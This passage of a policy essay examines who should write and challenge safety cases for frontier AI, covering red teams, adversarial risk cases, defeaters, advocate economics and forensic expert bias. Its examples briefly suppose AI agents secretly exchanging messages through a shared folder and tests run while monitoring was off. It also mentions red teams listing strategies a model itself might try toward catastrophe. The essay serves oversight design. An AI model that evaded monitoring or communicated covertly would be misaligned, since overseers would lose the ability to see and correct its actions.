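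An impact statement is also easier for a regulator to write than a safety case. The agency does not have to show that a project is harmless, and may approve a damaging one if it has properly described the damage and the alternatives. Its staff therefore do not have to argue for a conclusion, which Leveson would welcome. The statement mostly serves a single decision, whereas a platform's safety case has to describe how the crew will run it for decades, and someone has to keep that description accurate.

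### Nimrod and the military regulator

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave's review proposed giving this continuing job to Britain's military regulator. The regulator would own the safety cases for aircraft, and the armed services would write them instead of paying industry to do so (recommendations 22.1 and 22.3).

The two proposals address different problems. Having the services write the safety case would bring in people who know how crews use the aircraft. Giving the regulator ownership would put someone outside the project team in charge of it. That might have helped with the Nimrod, where the project team signed off the manufacturer's work without reading it carefully.

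The Ministry of Defence created the regulator but left ownership of the safety cases with the programme official and, once an aircraft is in service, with the Operating Duty Holder, who can ground it or change how crews fly it. A regulator that owned the case would be responsible for promises that only others could keep, and would have to check its own document for accuracy. The Ministry's arrangement therefore seems better than Haddon-Cave's on ownership, though he was right about who should write the cases.

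His proposal also had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack. The services and their regulator both belong to the Ministry of Defence, so moving the work between them did not let a private company escape responsibility.

### Could a government write the case for an AI model?

A government that wrote a safety case and then accepted it would be judging its own work. American practice partly solved this problem. The Commission's staff wrote the statement, an examiner heard witnesses from both sides, and a court could rule on whether the agency had done its job. A government AI institute could similarly write a safety case for a separate regulator to decide on. The two bodies would need different managers and preferably different ministers, because an official who rejected the safety case might otherwise embarrass their own boss. A court could check whether the institute had followed the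 procedure, but would probably defer to the institute on how a model behaves.

The company could also blame the government after an accident. Cullen's concern that state control weakens an operator's sense of responsibility applies fully here. A law could make the developer adopt the government's case, correct its errors and remain liable for harm. But the developer could fairly object if a court punished it for following a document it had not written and could not change. It would probably ask for legal protection in return, like the protection Ball's proposal offers to developers that submit to a private certifier. More protection would leave the developer with less to lose from running an unsafe system.

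Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues also don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because state inspections seemed to be failing, which gives these concerns some support.

However, Gujarat had 20,000 plants to regulate. Ball himself observes that only a few firms build frontier AI, and that the state could therefore oversee them without a massive increase in its capacity. HSE's offshore division more than doubled its staff in its first year. A well-funded institute could perhaps recruit enough people to study a few developers closely, or choose contractors and bill the developers for them. It would have much more trouble keeping up with changes. If a developer gave its agents a new tool, the developer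 would know right away, but the government's case would be out of date until somebody told the institute.

Even with more staff, the institute's engineers would be the ones to learn where the model's safeguards are weak. The developer's engineers, who choose those safeguards, would only receive the finished document.

Perhaps for these reasons, nobody prominent seems to be proposing that governments write the safety cases for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues leave the writing to developers. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify what developers write, Koivula and Tlaie want a fund to pay for assessments, and Ball wants private bodies to certify developers. The closest governments have come is in Britain and the United States, where government institutes have tested models in pilot projects with developers, sometimes with access to internal documents and the models' step-by-step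 reasoning.

A government could build on this without writing the whole safety case itself. Its institute could publish its own analysis of how a new model might cause severe harm, and finish it before reading the developer's argument, much as the Commission's staff had to write their statement before the examiner decided. The developer would then have to address each danger the institute listed in its safety case, and report any changes that made the list out of date.

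## Safety cases answered by an adversarial team

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer write its safety case and a team of outside experts write a risk case, arguing that the system is not safe enough. A regulator or an industry committee would read both and decide. A government institute that listed a model's dangers before reading the developer's argument would be doing part of the outside team's work.

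### Putting an AI system on trial

Clymer and colleagues start from Leveson's complaint that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice. A risk case makes it somebody's job to look for what is missing. They compare this to putting AI systems "on trial", and would like several rounds of written argument and reply, followed by discussion in person. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which include outside experts and hold formal votes. The public can often take part, and discussions go on the public record unless they involve sensitive commercial information.

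Clymer and colleagues want a second document, written by different people. They also mention Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases", but those were ordinary safety cases under a new name.

The comparison with a criminal trial is misleading about the burden of proof. In a trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, but with a safety case the burden is on the developer. The team writing the risk case therefore only has to show that the developer's argument fails, for instance because no test covers a plausible route to severe harm. It does not have to prove that the system would cause a catastrophe. If the decision-maker forgets this, a developer could win by pointing out that its opponents had not proved a catastrophe would happen.

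The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the proposal. It notes that a regulator needs technical expertise to evaluate a safety case, and suggests that reading a risk case alongside it could help where that expertise is lacking. This would help only partly, because a regulator that cannot follow one technical document will not necessarily understand two that contradict each other. Its staff could at least use the contradictions to decide where to look.

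Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations to achieve this. That would be expensive, because the red team would have to learn about the model from the beginning, while a developer can ask anyone who built the model to help with its safety case.

They also use a red team inside the developer's own safety case. To argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the developer has a red team list the strategies that a malicious user or the model itself might try. The team designs safe "proxy tasks" that anyone capable of following those strategies could do, and the developer shows that the model fails them even after training on demonstrations. The argument works only if the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the user or model it is imitating, so a weak red team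 would make the model look safer. In a risk case the incentive is reversed, because the team needs to find problems to make its argument.

### Attacking the developer's case

The simplest arrangement, used in the UK AI Security Institute's procedure, is for a red team to attack the developer's safety case rather than write a whole risk case of its own. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful at the moment for decisions inside companies, so the red team could be the developer's own staff. In one of their examples, though, the developer sends the case to a third party.

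In this procedure, the decision-maker sees only the cases that the red team has approved, which saves time but can hide the red team's earlier objections. If the red team rejected four drafts and accepted the fifth after the writer had softened a few claims, the decision-maker would want to know. The red team would also be under pressure to approve something as a launch approached. The team writing a risk case does not have to approve anything, and the decision-maker sees its disagreement in full. The Institute's procedure could provide some of this benefit if the red team had to forward its earlier objections with the approved case.

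### Writing objections into the argument

Another approach is to write the objections into the safety case itself. In eliminative argumentation, the authors increase confidence in a claim by looking for reasons to doubt it, called "defeaters", and eliminating them one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack.

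Suppose that an oil company claims a shutdown valve will close after an explosion, because it closed in a test. An AI developer claims that its agents cannot send each other messages, because none did so in a test. Each claim could face all three kinds of defeater:

| Defeater | What it attacks | The valve | The agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An identical valve on another platform failed after an explosion | Agents in an earlier run exchanged messages through a shared folder |
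| Undermining | The evidence | The company has rebuilt the valve since the test | The monitoring was off for part of the test |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The valve had power during the test, and an explosion could cut it | The test lasted an hour, and the agents will work for days |

The undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, because the evidence is accurate and the claim may be true. An inspector who checked the valve's certificate would find nothing wrong with it.

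Assurance 2.0, the method used in the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, makes this search a routine part of writing. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, writers and reviewers should identify all the defeaters and gather evidence about each. If the evidence refutes a defeater, they can dismiss it. If the evidence supports it, they have to change the argument or the system. They may also accept a defeater as a "residual doubt", but the case is incomplete until they have dealt with every one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also want the finished case to record the defeaters it has answered, so that later readers can check the answers.

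The method can include a counter-case, which is something like a small risk case. An author or reviewer states the opposite of a claim, for example that the agents can communicate, and builds an argument for it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents this as a way to reduce confirmation bias. The bargaining experiments give the idea some support, because students who listed the weaknesses in their own side's case became much less biased.

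However, a developer that controls the document can choose objections it knows how to answer. It can also accept a serious defeater as a residual doubt and carry on. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two examples of doubts that a safety case's authors should address: they may have left out some hazards, and personal bias may have affected the case. The authors are poorly placed to rule out either. Nobody can be sure of having found all the defeaters, because there may be hazards that nobody has thought of. The developer should therefore let outsiders add defeaters, and should need their agreement or the decision-maker's to delete one or declare it refuted.

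### Who would do the work

Clymer and colleagues specify outside experts and public funding for risk cases. The rest of this table shows one workable arrangement.

| | Who writes the objections | Who pays them | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | A second team at the developer, or a third party | The developer pays its own staff; a common fund pays a third party | The safety case and the evidence behind it |
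| Risk case | Outside experts | The regulator, or a common fund | The model, internal records and staff, with enough time and computing power to run tests |
| Defeaters in one argument | The developer's authors and outside reviewers | The developer pays its authors; a common fund pays the reviewers | The whole argument, including drafts and rejected evidence |

A developer should not choose or pay the outsiders in any of these arrangements, for the same reason that the plants in Gujarat should not have chosen their auditors. The risk-case team would probably have the most trouble getting access, because a developer has very little reason to help people whose job is to argue against its case, while it has some reason to help a reviewer who might approve it. A regulator could solve this by refusing to consider a safety case until the risk-case team confirmed that it had seen what it asked for,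 or by treating any denial of access as a gap in the developer's argument.

Paying the team for every objection would encourage it to raise many weak ones. A flat fee avoids this but does not reward extra effort. The regulator could combine a flat fee with a bonus for flaws that someone else can reproduce. For example, if the team gets the agents to exchange messages, the developer's engineers can repeat the experiment, so that flaw would earn the bonus. An objection that the model might behave differently in two years would not, but the team could still include it.

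### Why two opponents may find more than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator who looks for evidence on both sides. The decision-maker cannot observe how much effort goes into the search. In their model, the decision-maker can base pay only on the decision that follows from the evidence.

Suppose a regulator can ban an AI model, restrict it or release it freely. It bans the model if it has only evidence of danger, releases it freely if it has only evidence of safety, and restricts it if it has both or neither. An investigator who works hard and finds both kinds of evidence therefore produces the same decision as one who did nothing. If the regulator pays the investigator when it restricts the model, the investigator can collect the fee without looking. If it pays only for a ban or a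 free release, an investigator who has found evidence of danger would lose the fee by also finding evidence of safety.

In an invented example, each search costs £10,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of success, and nobody can hide what they find. An investigator who does one search earns the fee 40 per cent of the time. One who does both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which is 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the fee must be at least £125,000 to cover its cost. At that fee, the regulator pays an average of £60,000 for £20,000 worth of searching. If each search had at least a 50 per cent chance of success, no fee would make it worthwhile to do both.

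Now suppose the regulator hires one advocate for a ban and another for free release, and pays each only if the decision goes their way. Each advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A fee of about £42,000 is enough to make both of them search, and the regulator pays about £20,000 in total on average. For AI it could pay even less, because the developer already profits from a release and only the opponent needs a fee.

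The argument is weaker where a regulator can check the findings. Gujarat could pay neutral auditors for accuracy because engineers repeated some of the readings. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, allows contracts that reward the information itself and still concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. But for a routine measurement that someone else can repeat, an independent laboratory would be simpler than two advocates. Opponents are probably most useful for questions no laboratory can settle, such as which dangers the tests should cover.

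Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. He finds hearing the parties strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator knows as much on average as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. When neither side produces conclusive evidence, the arbitrator can still learn from the failure of the side that had to prove its point. The sceptical regulator who notices a missing valve certificate reasons in a similar way.

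Shin does not identify a point at which the adversarial procedure stops being better, but his explanation suggests that it would help least when the interested parties are poorly informed. In a 1996 version of the paper, he attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in what an interested party knows adds more value than the one before. If that holds for safety cases, giving the opposing team half of the relevant records would provide less than half of the benefit of giving it all of them. A dispute between a developer and outsiders who have read only its public report is far from a contest between two informed parties.

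Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reach a less favourable conclusion, finding that neither an adversarial system nor a neutral investigator is always better. The parties have better information, but the investigator does not take a side. In their model, each party shows the court its most favourable evidence and the court works from the difference, while the investigator takes the average of a sample.

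Unequal budgets could be a particular problem. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, so the true average is 50. The developer runs it 19 times and reports only the best score, which will be about 95 on average. If the opposing team also runs it 19 times and reports only the worst score, that will be about 5 on average, and a decision-maker who splits the difference gets 50. If the team can afford only four runs, its worst score will be about 20 on average, and splitting the difference gives 57.5. The model looks safer only because its developer ran more tests. This is a good reason to require equal effort from both sides, as Clymer and colleagues want, and to make both sides report every run.

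### Experts who knew which side had hired them

These models assume that the advocates know they are partisan, but an experiment on expert witnesses suggests that people can take a side without realising it. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files and assess the risk posed by sex offenders. The researchers led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence.

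Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers had offered 118 experts free training on two standard risk-assessment tools in return for later work on what seemed to be a real legal case. A lawyer spent about 15 minutes telling each of the 108 who came back that they were helping the prosecution or the defence. The experts then scored three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the case was not real.

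| | Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Static-99 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sides | Prosecution experts scored offenders about 3 points higher on average | The same pattern, but smaller |
| Large gaps when the researchers paired experts from opposite sides | Prosecution score more than 6 points higher in 29 per cent of pairs | Prosecution score more than two standard errors higher in 18 to 20 per cent of pairs |

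Ordinary error should produce a gap of more than six points in that direction in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. The usual threshold for danger on the checklist is a score of 30, so a gap this large can move an offender across it. Across the files and tools, the two groups differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

The experts leaned towards the side that hired them even though they were trained, the files were identical and the lawyer's talk was short. A risk-case team would spend months working together against a developer, so it would presumably lean at least as far towards its own side. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side can make experts feel part of a team, and that they may then emphasise the evidence that suits it. But Murrie says that some of the experts showed no bias, according to the Association for Psychological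 Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

The experiment is evidence against trusting a risk case merely because its writers own no shares in the developer. No group scored the files for a neutral employer, so the experiment does not show which side was closer to the truth. A decision-maker cannot assume the right answer lies halfway between the developer's and its opponents'.

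Asking the experts to watch for bias would probably not help much. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers later sent the experts their scores, most thought the problem was somebody else. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An AI safety organisation could easily see the bias in a developer's safety case and miss the bias in its own reply.

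Experts can also choose a side before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about cases that could end in a death sentence. About two-thirds would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Nine per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. A call for people to write risk cases about AI might similarly attract those who already think developers should slow down. They may be right and know the dangers well, but a regulator should also recruit people who do not share that view.

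The bias was also much larger on the more subjective of the two tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. A regulator should therefore give more weight to a demonstrated fault than to a team's rating of how dangerous a model is. It could also have one laboratory run the tests that both sides request, without telling the staff who requested which. Both teams would then have the same results, though they would still argue about what those results meant.

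### What an adversarial team's silence is worth

An example shows how much difference an adversarial team could make. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 systems have a serious flaw, and the developer's safety case reveals the flaw in half of them. The other 100 flawed systems have clean safety cases, as do the 800 sound systems, so a system with a clean case has a 100 in 900, or 11.1 per cent, chance of a serious flaw.

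An adversarial team now examines the 900 systems with clean cases. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare different teams:

| Who has looked | Flawed systems unchallenged | Sound systems unchallenged | Chance that an unchallenged system is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 100 | 800 | 11.1 per cent |
| Team with its own evidence, which finds 60 per cent of the remaining flaws | 40 | 800 | 4.8 per cent |
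| Team with only the developer's evidence, which finds 20 per cent | 80 | 800 | 9.1 per cent |
| Team with its own evidence, which finds 60 per cent but also objects to 30 per cent of sound systems | 40 | 560 | 6.7 per cent |

Access accounts for the difference between 4.8 and 9.1 per cent. A team that sees only the developer's evidence can notice a bad inference, but it cannot find the test that the developer never ran. If the team raises no objections, that is only weak evidence that the safety case is sound, and a developer that advertised the team's approval would be exaggerating its significance.

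A team can have full access and still do no better if it thinks like the developer. Suppose a very capable team, working alone, would find 120 of the original 200 flaws. If these include all 100 that the developer has already revealed, the team adds only 20, which is 20 per cent of what remained, and the decision-maker is back at 9.1 per cent. Financial independence would not prevent this, because two teams that trained at the same few companies and use the same tests could have the same blind spots. A regulator should therefore ask what a team would look for that the developer would not.

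The team that raises false alarms objects to 240 sound systems, or 24 per cent of all 1,000. The chance that an unchallenged system is flawed rises from 4.8 to 6.7 per cent because these objections remove sound systems from the unchallenged group. The number of flawed systems that get through is 40 in both cases. If the team objected to half of the sound systems, its silence would be no more reassuring than that of the team with poor access.

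The team's objections lose more of their value as evidence than its silence does. The team makes 300 objections, of which 60 are correct, so an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 11.1 to only 20 per cent. A regulator that blocked every challenged system would stop four sound ones for each flawed one. Developers would complain, with some justice, and the regulator might start to dismiss objections as routine. If it dismissed half of them without investigating, 30 of the 60 flaws the team had found would still get through.

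The example also assumes that the developer reveals half of its flaws whether or not an adversarial team follows. It might reveal more if it expected a hostile team to find them. But its engineers might also stop writing down their doubts, knowing that opponents would quote them. Suppose the developer revealed only 30 per cent, leaving 140 hidden flaws, and its engineers kept such guarded records that the team found only 20 per cent of those flaws. That would leave 112 flawed systems among 912, or 12.3 per cent, which is worse than having no adversarial team. A regulator could reduce this danger by never punishing honest admissions.

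The decision-maker still has to understand both documents to separate the 60 correct objections from the 240 mistaken ones. Counting how many objections each side has answered is not enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers some questions for testing this understanding. One is which claims in the safety case the decision-maker could remove without changing the decision. Another is what they might have misjudged if the decision proves unsafe six months later. A good risk case should help a regulator answer the second question before the system is released. A regulator who has read the risk case and still cannot answer it should ask both teams to explain where they disagree.
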